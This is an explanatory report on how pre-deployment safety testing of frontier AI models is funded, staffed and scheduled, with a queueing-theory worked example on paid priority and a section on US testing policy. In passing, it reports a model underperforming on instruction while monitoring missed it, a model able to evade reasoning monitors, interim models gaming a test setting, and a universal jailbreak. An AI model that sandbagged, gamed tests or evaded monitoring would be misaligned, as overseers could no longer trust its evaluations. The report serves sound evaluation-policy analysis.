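# Funding, Staffing and Fees in Pre-Deployment Safety Testing of AI Models

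## What testing before release requires and who pays for it

Pre-deployment testing examines an AI model for dangerous capabilities, unwanted behaviour and weak safeguards before its release. It mainly covers frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Developers do much of the testing themselves and also give access to outside evaluators. Some evaluators are public bodies, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a centre in the US Commerce Department, CAISI, which took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. Others are nonprofits, such as METR, which measures how well models work on their own, and SecureBio, which studies catastrophic biological risks. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Nine countries and the European Union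 work on shared methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) sets out common guidance for evaluators.

Outside tests mostly examine what a model could do for someone who means harm and whether its safeguards would stop that person. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, treats these as separate stages, capability assessment and mitigations assessment. It says outsiders can help with both by confirming a company's claims with independent methods and by adding expertise. How much outside testers find and how long the developer waits for them depend on how many testers there are, who pays them, and what happens when time runs out.

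### From access agreement to report

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is a convenient model to follow, because the work of two outside evaluators is on record.

A test starts with an agreement on which versions of the model the evaluator can use, for how long, and who controls the write-up. SecureBio publishes the terms it asks for, which include access to a snapshot close to the version customers will get and another without safety filters or safety training. SecureBio keeps control of the methods and analysis. It shows the developer a draft so the developer can point out confidential business information, but not remove bad results.

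The hardest thing to obtain at this step is a version of the model with fewer safeguards, because only the developer can supply it. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on the model that followed GPT-5.5, one task was to design genetic sequences that evade the screening tools of companies that sell synthetic DNA. The launch version refused, but a variant without trained refusals set a new high score and, on most attempts, found a known but inconvenient way past a commercial screening algorithm. An evaluator with only the launch version would not have learned that the model could do this.

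SecureBio had access to two checkpoints (saved versions) of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters, but the model kept its trained refusals. On a nine-task protein-design workflow, the model refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining runs.

The next step is a secure set-up. Staff need a protected connection to an unreleased and possibly dangerous model, tools for it to use, and a closed environment for it to act in. Engineers, suitable facilities and calendar time limit this step, and a fault can spoil evidence that later steps depend on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with its September flagship, reports that AISI ran into such a fault. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing, and AISI intends to use those summaries to monitor models during its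 cyber tests. An evaluator that already owns the facilities has less to set up. Partly for this reason, Mingyan Liu proposes federally funded research centres as assessors in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She grants that an extra assessor takes time and money, but thinks this is manageable where secure facilities and technical staff are in place.

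Once the model is connected, evaluators can run automated tests, some of which resemble exams. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, and GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any human specialist who had taken it. In agentic tests, the model gets software tools and a goal and has to work through many steps, for instance writing code that makes a laboratory robot assemble DNA. The main limits on automated testing are computing power and time. An evaluator in a hurry will tend to keep the exam-style tests, which are quick to run, and drop the agentic ones, which are closer to real misuse.

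Evaluators also have to repeat each test, because a model can fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next. If a model completes a dangerous task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of missing the capability in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5%, evaluators miss it 95% of the time with one run, about 60% with ten, and about 8% with fifty. SecureBio ran its question sets at least ten times on GPT-5.5 and the protein-design tasks at least twenty times. More repetition uses proportionally more computing power, so running fewer repetitions is an easy way to save, but it makes evaluators more likely to miss rare successes.

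Expert probing needs people rather than machines. Three SecureBio scientists with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours in total, or roughly one working day each, in open-ended conversation with the two GPT-5.5 checkpoints. They found that a harmless-sounding framing could weaken refusals, and that the model misread a published paper and kept defending its mistake until someone pointed it out. They did not systematically try to break the safeguards, so SecureBio said it was uncertain whether these would hold against a highly motivated user. That gap in testing came from a shortage of expert hours or a choice about how to use them, and more computing power would not have closed it.

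Analysis also takes specialists with time to read what the model did as well as its score; otherwise, misleading scores go into the report. GPT-5.5 sometimes output a refusal and then completed part of the task, so counting refusals would have made it look safer than it was. Scores can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI's staff, reading transcripts from one protein test, noticed that some interim versions of Astra had inferred how many correct answers to expect from a setting in the test environment with "single_true" in its name.

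The evaluator then shares its findings with the developer, which can correct misunderstandings and start fixing problems. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that, ideally, a model would be tested, fixed and tested again before the company decides whether to release it. Calendar time is the main constraint on this stage, and because retesting comes last, it is affected most when the schedule slips.

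According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), a newsletter article, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only the company's assurance. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio assessed the biology safeguards only after OpenAI had given the model to a limited set of organisations. It found that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best performers refuse more than 90%, a result that would have been more useful before OpenAI shared the model.

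### Why a hurried test can look complete

Thoroughness means how many risks a test covers, how hard evaluators try to bring out each one, and how many times they repeat the attempt. Readers can't tell any of this from a score, because a percentage can come from two runs or fifty, and a category of risk that evaluators skipped produces no bad results.

Reassuring results are the hardest to interpret. If an evaluator finds no jailbreak in six hours, the safeguards may be strong or the search may have been weak, whereas any jailbreak it does find is real however short the test. OpenAI describes its capability results for Astra as a lower bound, since better prompting, further training or longer runs could reveal more capability. Models may also be able to hide what they can do. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy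 fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and the first layer of the company's production monitoring caught almost none of this. This is weaker evidence than unprompted underperformance would be, but it means that even the evaluator can mistake a low score for low capability.

Fuller reporting would help outsiders judge developers' safety tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what developers should disclose about their tests for chemical and biological dangers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared published reports with that standard and found large gaps. OpenAI's 2025 report on its o3 model met, at least in part, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory-protocol test and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for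 any single test. In autumn 2026, Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, told NPR that transparency was still "quite poor overall".

### Four business days with GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's own framework. This level means roughly that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The case for a long outside examination was therefore especially strong.

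SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for the assessment. SecureBio cut its scope to fit, then had only four business days, or six calendar days, as NPR reported from the nonprofit's own disclosure. According to the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, which SecureBio helped to write, at least 20 business days are often necessary. SecureBio still ran its virology test, on which Astra got the highest score the group had recorded, 57.8%, along with agentic tasks, checks on refusals and manual probing. OpenAI's summary of this work in the system card gives the scores to one decimal place but omits how long SecureBio had, so a reader with only the card could easily take the work for a full assessment.

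AISI's limits are easier to see because the card records them. AISI ran four non-agentic tests of whether Astra could escape monitoring by people or software that read its written reasoning. Astra could solve maths problems with an estimated time horizon of 30.9 minutes without writing out any reasoning, against 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also obeyed instructions about what its written reasoning should look like in 93% of samples, up from 48%. AISI concluded that Astra has capabilities that could help it evade monitoring. Only slower, agentic tests could have shown whether it could do so in practice over a long task, and AISI was not able to complete them. AISI added that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

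Disclosed testing windows are often short. The blogger miclchen collected figures up to April 2026 in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of an AI model and then spot-checked them, so they are a rough guide. All the entries in the table except Astra come from that list.

| Model and release date | Outside evaluator | Disclosed testing time |
|---|---|---|
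| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days |

The evaluators and their tests differ, so the rows do not establish a trend. Many other models had outside testers who never disclosed how long they had access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to give a verdict on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, saying the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop.

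Evaluators may have little choice but to accept such terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", so an evaluator that insists on 20 business days may get no time at all. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another nonprofit evaluator, said outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and he expects the situation to get worse.

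### Four ways to pay

Testing requires specialists, computing power and secure facilities, and evaluators fund these in different ways. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money in other cases, but it never accepts funding that depends on the results. METR accepts free use of developers' models but no other payment from them, and it says this access still gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. AISI is a government body and is publicly funded.

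An appropriation is money that a legislature grants to a public body from general revenue. A tester funded this way does not need to please developers, but it receives no extra money when more models arrive, and queues grow quickly once testers are almost always busy.

A user fee is a charge on the company whose product is being reviewed. The reviewer's income rises with its workload, which lets it hire more staff but also gives it an incentive to satisfy the companies that pay, especially by reviewing quickly.

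Under a direct contract, the developer chooses an evaluator and pays it. The evaluator has reason to be quick and agreeable, because the developer also decides who gets the next job.

A levy is a compulsory charge on the whole industry that does not depend on any one review or its result. The money can go into a common pool, from which a third party pays the evaluators. An evaluator paid this way gains nothing by pleasing the company it tests, but it has reason to please whoever runs the pool and assigns the work.

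## How waiting lines for testing behave, with a worked example

An evaluator's funding, whatever its source, pays for testing capacity, which is the amount of testing its staff, computing power and secure facilities can complete in a given time. How long models wait depends heavily on utilisation, the average share of that capacity in use. The worked example below uses round numbers for simplicity and does not describe a real evaluator.

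### One team at 80% utilisation

Suppose developers submit models at random moments, 0.4 a week on average, or about 21 a year. One team tests them in order of arrival and takes an average of two weeks per model. Test lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short tests and a few very long ones. The team's utilisation, the share of time it is busy, is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, or 80%.

If the average wait before testing starts is W weeks, a model spends an average of W + 2 weeks waiting or under test. Since 0.4 models arrive each week, an average of 0.4 × (W + 2) models are waiting or under test at any moment. A new arrival has to wait for all of them to finish, which takes an average of 2 weeks each. This includes the model already under test, because with exponential test times, a test that has run for a while still has 2 weeks to go on average. So W = 2 × 0.4 × (W + 2) = 0.8W + 1.6,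 which gives W = 8 weeks.

If ρ is utilisation and s is the average test length, the same steps give W = ρs/(1 − ρ). The denominator is the team's spare capacity, and waits rise steeply as it shrinks. With two-week tests, the average wait is 2 weeks at 50% utilisation, 8 weeks at 80%, 18 weeks at 90% and 38 weeks at 95%. Fewer than three extra models a year are enough to raise utilisation from 80% to 90%.

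A team with a fifth of its time free can still keep models waiting for two months, because models often arrive close together and the team can't save up its idle weeks for those times. If a model came exactly every two and a half weeks and every test took exactly two, none would wait. A team uses its spare capacity to clear a backlog, so one with 20% to spare needs about 20 weeks to work off four extra weeks of testing, and one with 5% to spare needs about 80.

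Uneven test lengths add to the wait too. If every test took exactly two weeks, with arrivals still random, the average wait would fall from 8 weeks to 4.

### Paying to go first

Drug companies and visa applicants can pay some government agencies for faster decisions. No AI evaluator appears to sell faster safety testing, but the theory of waiting lines gives a good idea of what paid priority would do.

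Let half of the models pay to go first, with no new staff. A paying model moves ahead of every model that has not paid, but does not interrupt a test under way. Cobham (1954), in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, worked out the average waits under this rule, with crowded military communication channels in mind. For a single team, the wait of any class is

½λE[t²] / [(1 − A)(1 − B)]

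Here λ is the arrival rate and E[t²] is the average of the squared test length. A is the utilisation due to higher classes alone, and B is A plus the class's own utilisation. The numerator is the average time a new arrival waits for the test under way to finish. In the example it is 1.6 weeks, because the team is busy 80% of the time and a test under way has 2 weeks left on average.

Payers have top priority and account for 0.4 of utilisation, so they wait 1.6/0.6 = 2.7 weeks. The others wait 1.6/(0.6 × 0.2) = 13.3 weeks. Priority shortens payers' wait by 5.3 weeks and lengthens the others' by the same amount, leaving the average at 8 weeks.

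| Share of models paying | Payers' wait (weeks) | Others' wait (weeks) | Average wait (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 13.3 | 8.0 |
| 75% | 4.0 | 20.0 | 8.0 |
| All | 8.0 | – | 8.0 |

Each additional payer lengthens the wait in both classes, so Cobham advised keeping high-priority traffic as rare as possible. The average wait stays the same because payers, who wait less, make up a larger share of the total. Once everyone pays the fee, everyone waits 8 weeks, just as they did when no one paid.

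Developers could all end up paying for priority even if none of them wanted to. When hardly anyone pays, paying saves a developer 6.4 weeks. When nearly everyone pays, it saves 32 weeks, because a developer who doesn't pay waits 40 weeks and one who does waits 8. Suppose a week of delay costs every developer $1 million. A fee below $6.4 million is then worth paying whatever the others do, so all of them pay it and wait as long as they would if nobody had. Between $6.4 million and $32 million, each developer's best choice depends on what the others do, and they can settle into either nobody paying or everybody paying. Hassin and Haviv, in *To Queue or Not to Queue*, prove this pattern for a line where payers can interrupt service. Cobham's rule against interruption changes the thresholds but not the pattern.

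The case for paid priority is stronger when delay costs some developers more than others. Hassin and Haviv report a result due to Ghanem that the total cost of waiting is lowest when those who lose most from delay go first, and that well-chosen prices lead people to sort themselves into that order. Suppose each week of delay costs half of the developers $3 million each and the other half $1 million each. If models are tested in order of arrival, waiting costs an average of $16 million per model. If the $3 million group goes first, the average cost falls to about $10.7 million, although the average wait is still 8 weeks. A priority fee of $20 million would be worth paying for the $3 million group but not for the other, as long as only the $3 million group paid.

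The saving goes to developers. The price a company will pay to skip the line reflects the sales it would lose by waiting. It doesn't measure how dangerous the model is or how much the public would gain from testing it early. A public tester might well want to test the riskiest model first.

### What reordering a line cannot do

The fixed average in the table is an instance of a general law. Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved that if you multiply each class's average wait by its share of utilisation and add the results, the total is the same under a wide range of rules for ordering the line. In the example, 0.4 × 2.7 + 0.4 × 13.3 comes to 6.4, as does 0.8 × 8. It follows, as Virtamo notes in *Priority queues*, that any rule that shortens one class's wait lengthens another's.

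*On Kleinrock's Theorem* sets out the law's conditions: no team stands idle while a model is waiting, the order of the line doesn't affect when models arrive or how long their tests take, and nobody interrupts a test. A priority scheme that reduces waiting overall has to break one of these conditions or change the testing capacity, for instance by spending the fees on staff.

The law fixes a weighted total of the waits, which matches the plain average only if all classes need equally long tests. Suppose instead that half of the models need one week of testing on average and half need three, again with exponential times. The average wait is 10 weeks if models are tested in order of arrival, 7.5 weeks if the quick tests go first, and 15 weeks if the slow ones do. The developers most willing to pay for priority might be those with the largest and most capable models, which plausibly take longest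 to test. If so, paid priority would raise the average wait.

Priority also matters more as a line gets busier. If submissions rose to 0.6 a week, one team would face 1.2 weeks of work every week. Payers, who account for half of that work, would still get their tests, while the ordinary line would grow for as long as the overload lasted. Cobham had thought his formula would still give the payers' wait in such a case, but he conceded in *Priority Assignment* (1955) that it does not.

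### Shorter tests or a second team

The cheapest way to shorten the line is to spend less time testing each model. If the team shortens its average test by a quarter, from 2 weeks to 1.5, utilisation falls to 60% and the average wait falls by almost three-quarters, to 0.6 × 1.5/0.4 = 2.25 weeks.

An evaluator under pressure will be tempted to shorten its tests, because developers notice the shorter wait at once, but the loss of thoroughness may never be discovered. If the team saved the time by repeating each task 30 times instead of 40, its chance of missing a capability that appears in 5% of attempts would rise from about 13% to about 21%.

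Adding a second team shortens waits far more, without reducing the testing. If both teams take models from a single line, a model waits only when both teams are busy, which happens to 23% of arrivals. These models wait 1.67 weeks on average, so the average wait across all models is 0.38 weeks, or less than three days.

The wait also depends on how the two teams divide the work. If the second team serves only payers, and half of the models come from payers, each team has its own line and is busy 40% of the time. The wait in each line is then 0.4 × 2/0.6 = 1.33 weeks. That is much shorter than 8 weeks but three and a half times the wait with shared teams, because one team can be idle while models queue for the other.

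Such a split is also unlikely to last, since developers who pay wait as long as everyone else and gain nothing from the fee. Developers would switch back to the free line until the paid one was short enough to be worth the fee. If developers paid for a quarter of the models, for instance, those models would wait half a week and the rest 3 weeks.

The fees could instead fund a second team that serves everyone, with payers still going first. Payers would then wait 0.29 weeks and non-payers 0.48 weeks, so even developers who never paid would wait far less than with one team. Paid priority can therefore help non-payers when the fees add capacity, but if they don't, and tests are of equal length, it can only move non-payers back in line.

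But the new capacity removes most of the value of priority. Going first would now save a developer about 0.19 weeks, worth about $190,000 at $1 million a week. A tester that relied on selling priority would therefore lose most of its income by adding capacity.

An equal charge on every model avoids this. If the second team cost $20 million a year, the charge would be just under $1 million per model, and each model would wait 7.6 weeks less. Every developer would prefer others to pay, which is a reason to make the charge compulsory.

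Adding the second team would leave each team idle 60% of the time, which a budget office may see as waste. Hassin and Haviv cite work by Mendelson against that view, since short waits can require low utilisation.

### Tolls that keep some models out of the line

A fee can also shorten a line by discouraging some customers from joining. Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, studied customers who see how long a line is before deciding whether to join. Each customer weighs their own wait against the value of the service but ignores the delay they cause to later arrivals, so lines tend to grow longer than is good for the customers as a group.

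The neglected cost is large when a team is busy. In the worked example, where every model joins, each waits 8 weeks itself, but an additional model adds about 40 weeks to the waits of all the others together. (This is the arrival rate, 0.4, times the slope of the average wait, s²/(1 − ρ)² = 100.)

Naor's remedy is a toll on joining. Keep the same team and arrival rate, let developers see the line, and suppose that a test is worth as much to each of them as avoiding 20 weeks of delay. Naor's formulas then give three outcomes:

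| Toll, in weeks of delay | Developers join if the models ahead number | Share turned away |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fewer than 10 | 2% |
| 10 to 12, best for developers as a group | Fewer than 4 | 12% |
| 16, best for the toll collector | Fewer than 2 | 26% |

The last row reflects Naor's warning that an agency maximising its own revenue will charge too much. Hilderbrand and Edelson (1975) qualified this in *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes*. They found that the revenue-maximising toll equals the best one if all customers value their time equally and the seller can charge a two-part tariff. If customers value their time differently, the revenue-maximising toll can be higher than, equal to or lower than the best one.

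The last column matters most for AI testing. Naor stated that a toll makes sense only if customers can go without the service, because it works by turning some of them away. If testing is voluntary, a developer put off by the toll may release its model untested. Developers can't leave the line when the law requires a test, so the toll raises money without shortening the line, unless it also discourages them from building or releasing models.

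Naor's calculation also includes only the customers' gains and losses. An untested model may harm people outside the line, and including that harm would lower the best toll, perhaps to the point where the public should subsidise testing. A user fee is therefore a poor way to shorten the line, though it can still make sense as a way to fund capacity.

Controlling the length of a line does not require money either. Naor noted that a cap on the number waiting would have the same effect as the toll, and *Regulating an observable M/M/1 queue* (Haviv and Oz, 2015) proposed other methods without payments. But a cap on the line for safety testing has the same drawback as a toll, because somebody has to decide what happens to the models it excludes.

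### Why a seller may keep the ordinary line slow

A tester that sells priority is paid for the difference in waiting time between its paid and free lines. It can widen that difference by speeding up the paid line or slowing down the free one, and slowing the free line is usually cheaper.

Hassin and Haviv trace this worry to the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who claimed that corrupt officials deliberately cause delays to attract bribes. Lui objected that working faster burdens the official, who may have no reason to do it without payments. Hassin then compared the speed chosen by a profit-maximising seller of priority with the speed that would be best for everyone, and proved that the seller never works faster than that and may work more slowly. Lui and Hassin can both be right, because payments may speed up a tester that had no money before, and the tester may still stop expanding too early.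 Once it serves everyone who wants a test, working even faster narrows the gap between the lines and reduces what developers will pay.

*Incentive-Compatible Revenue Management in Queueing Systems* (Afèche, 2013) showed that a seller may go further and add delay on purpose. In its model, a firm serves impatient and patient customers but can't tell which is which, so it offers a menu of prices and waiting times. Serving impatient customers first minimizes the total cost of delay. But the firm may earn more if it also makes patient customers wait longer than its capacity requires, because impatient customers will then pay more to avoid the slow option. This is profitable only under certain conditions on prices, waiting times and the size of each group. Depending on the case, it can happen when capacity is plentiful or when it is scarce, so extra staff alone would not rule it out.

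In the worked example with two shared teams and payers going first, priority saves a developer 0.19 weeks. If the evaluator held every ordinary report for four weeks after finishing it, paying would save about 4.2 weeks, and the most a developer would pay would rise from about $190,000 to $4.2 million.

*Dynamic Pricing and Release Time Control for Service Systems* examines this kind of hold, in which the firm finishes a job but delays handing it over. The hold is worthwhile when the line is short, because a long line already gives impatient customers a reason to pay. In the paper's main numerical tests, the option to hold finished work raised revenue by 11% on average and 49% at most.

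These results are about firms that maximise revenue, which a public institute or a nonprofit may not aim to do. But an evaluator that pays its staff out of priority fees would face some of the same pressure, since every hire that shortened the ordinary line would also cut its income. Publishing the waits in both lines would make deliberate delay easier to spot. A firmer safeguard would be to have someone other than the evaluator set the fee and to reserve the revenue for shared capacity.

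### Where AI testing differs from the example

The assumption of random arrivals suits a telephone exchange with thousands of independent callers better than it suits safety testing, where only a few companies build frontier models and each may have several in line at once. A developer that pays to move one model forward may delay another of its own. A large developer also has more bargaining power than any customer in Cobham's or Naor's models, because the evaluator would lose much of its work if that developer left.

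Developers and evaluators can shorten waits by booking slots in advance. If one model arrived exactly every two and a half weeks, with test lengths still varying, the average wait would be about 3.4 weeks instead of 8. But a developer can also fix its release date and leave the evaluator with whatever time remains. The shortage then leads to a shorter test instead of a recorded wait, so short waits don't prove that capacity is adequate. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, which fits this pattern. A legal deadline for testing would have a similar effect if the developer could release the model once the deadline passed.

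Rival developers tend to release models close together, which makes waits longer than the example suggests. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. If three models reached one idle team on the same day, and each needed two weeks of testing, the second would wait two weeks and the third four. If models always arrived in pairs, but the yearly number stayed the same as in the example, the average wait would rise from 8 weeks to 13.

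Paid priority would not reduce congestion when arrivals cluster. *An Alternative Proof of a Conservation Law for the Queue G/G/1* extends Kleinrock's law to more general patterns of arrival, so paying still only changes who goes first. But going first is worth more between rivals than in the example, because the payer is also buying a delay for the other company. Bids could therefore climb well above the payer's own losses from waiting.

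Hiring more staff doesn't help an evaluator that has no model to test. ITPro, citing Politico, reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the September models with Britain's AISI until US authorities had tested them. When one evaluator can start only after another finishes, its wait includes the model's time in the other's line and the other's entire test.

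## The United States: a small federal testing centre and a 30-day window

Most companies that build frontier models are American, but the federal office that tests their models is small. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Early in President Trump's second term, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

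The centre tests models before release and, until June 2026, published reports on how some of them performed. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, called it the government's main body for this work. The centre's subjects include cyberattacks, biological weapons and the abilities of foreign models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, many people think it has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But neither the government nor the companies are legally required to listen to them.

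Developers take part through voluntary agreements. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements had no provision for telling the public about the tests. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it would also work with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of large developers to five. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

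### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same amount as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Other published figures put its budget at about $15 million. The difference, according to Transformer, comes from a $10 million loan spread over two years, which adds about $5 million to what the centre can spend this year. The loan is from the Technology Modernization Fund, which federal agencies normally use to upgrade their computer systems. Once it runs out, the centre's budget will return to $10 million unless Congress appropriates more.

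The same difference explains why comparisons with Britain vary. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts the American budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million, so the two comparisons imply roughly the same British budget.

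The $10 million is a ceiling. For 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million through CAISI, according to the text quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. NIST (2026) used a slightly higher figure, $11.0 million, as the centre's starting point in its plans for 2027. The difference is unexplained, but the centre's budget is small either way.

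Three years of appropriations come to $30 million. Even if the centre had spent all of it on its more than 40 evaluations, and nothing on other duties such as writing guidance and advising other agencies, the average would be less than $750,000 per evaluation. Developers can spend more than that on testing a single release. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of time on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, to test GPT-5.6, according to a report in The Information cited in The Tech Portal's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout delayed amid US national security review* (2026). At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the computing alone would cost $1.4 million, or 14% of CAISI's yearly appropriation.

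Money is only part of the staffing problem. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants the centre to attract them for "tours of duty", periods of government service within a mostly private-sector career. H.R. 9363, a bill to establish the centre in law, would also cap how many "critical technical experts" it could hire. *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, proposed removing the cap in June but withdrew the amendment because the right number was not yet clear.

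### The June order and its window

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine some models before release. He had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls the June order a scaled-back version and cites reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had objected to the draft. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, Trump said he rejected the draft because he didn't want the government to slow innovation.

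*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets up the review in stages. Federal agencies first develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals.

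The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Under its own terms, the order also cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Developers can decline to take part, and the order does not require those that do to hold a model back if testing is unfinished when the window closes. The window is still long enough to affect launch planning. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, advised companies to consider whether their release schedules should allow for it.

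Thirty days would be generous compared with the time outside testers have recently had. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, an assessment often needs at least 20 business days, which would just fit in the full window if staff started almost at once.

The order sets a maximum length for the window but no minimum, and any time a model spends waiting for a free team shortens its test. If three models entered the window on the same day and one team split its time equally among them, each would get the equivalent of ten days of testing. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify some risks, that companies might decline to join, and that the government might define covered models too narrowly.

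The definition depends on cyber capability alone, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was unremarkable at hacking would not qualify. CAISI tests for both kinds of danger, but the order does not mention the centre. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge and requires them only to consult NIST. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

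The order also provides no money for testing. Its tasks are subject to available appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service noted that it left unclear what resources agencies would have for the technical work. Its only hiring measure expands an existing recruitment programme for federal cybersecurity specialists.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August but did not publish it. CBS News reported that it was still confidential in September, so outsiders could not tell what standards the government was asking companies to meet. Neither the companies nor the government has to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted Astra and had found the process "productive". It is not clear from his remark how long the government had the model or what it found. The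 Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

CAISI has a part in the framework, although the order does not mention it. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, an October Reuters report published by CNA, describes the centre as playing a role in the administration's testing of frontier systems before deployment. How the centre and the security agencies divide this work is not public.

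### Waiting for a test and waiting for a decision

In June 2026, before the framework was ready, the government delayed models from two companies. A shortage of testers does not seem to have caused either delay.

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were already available when the government, citing national security, ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models, according to *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Anthropic then paused access to both models. The decision to issue the order was formally the Commerce Department's, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders.

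CAISI seems to have tested a model days before Anthropic took it offline, and the centre's head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. According to Transformer, these evaluations had little influence on what followed. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while another White House official argued for terms friendlier to industry. Because the testing came before the suspension, and negotiations determined how long the suspension lasted, doubling the number of testers would not have brought the models back sooner.

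OpenAI's case is less clear. On 26 June the company said it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The request came from two White House offices, those of Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A small group of partners, reportedly about 20 business customers, got the model first, and the government had to approve each one. OpenAI expected to widen access within a few weeks if government agencies found no major problems, so some of the delay may have been testing time.

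Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but he disliked "the government picking the customers". Test results can inform the choice of customers, but someone still has to judge who can be trusted with the model. The administration eventually approved a wider release, and Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in both the delay and the approval.

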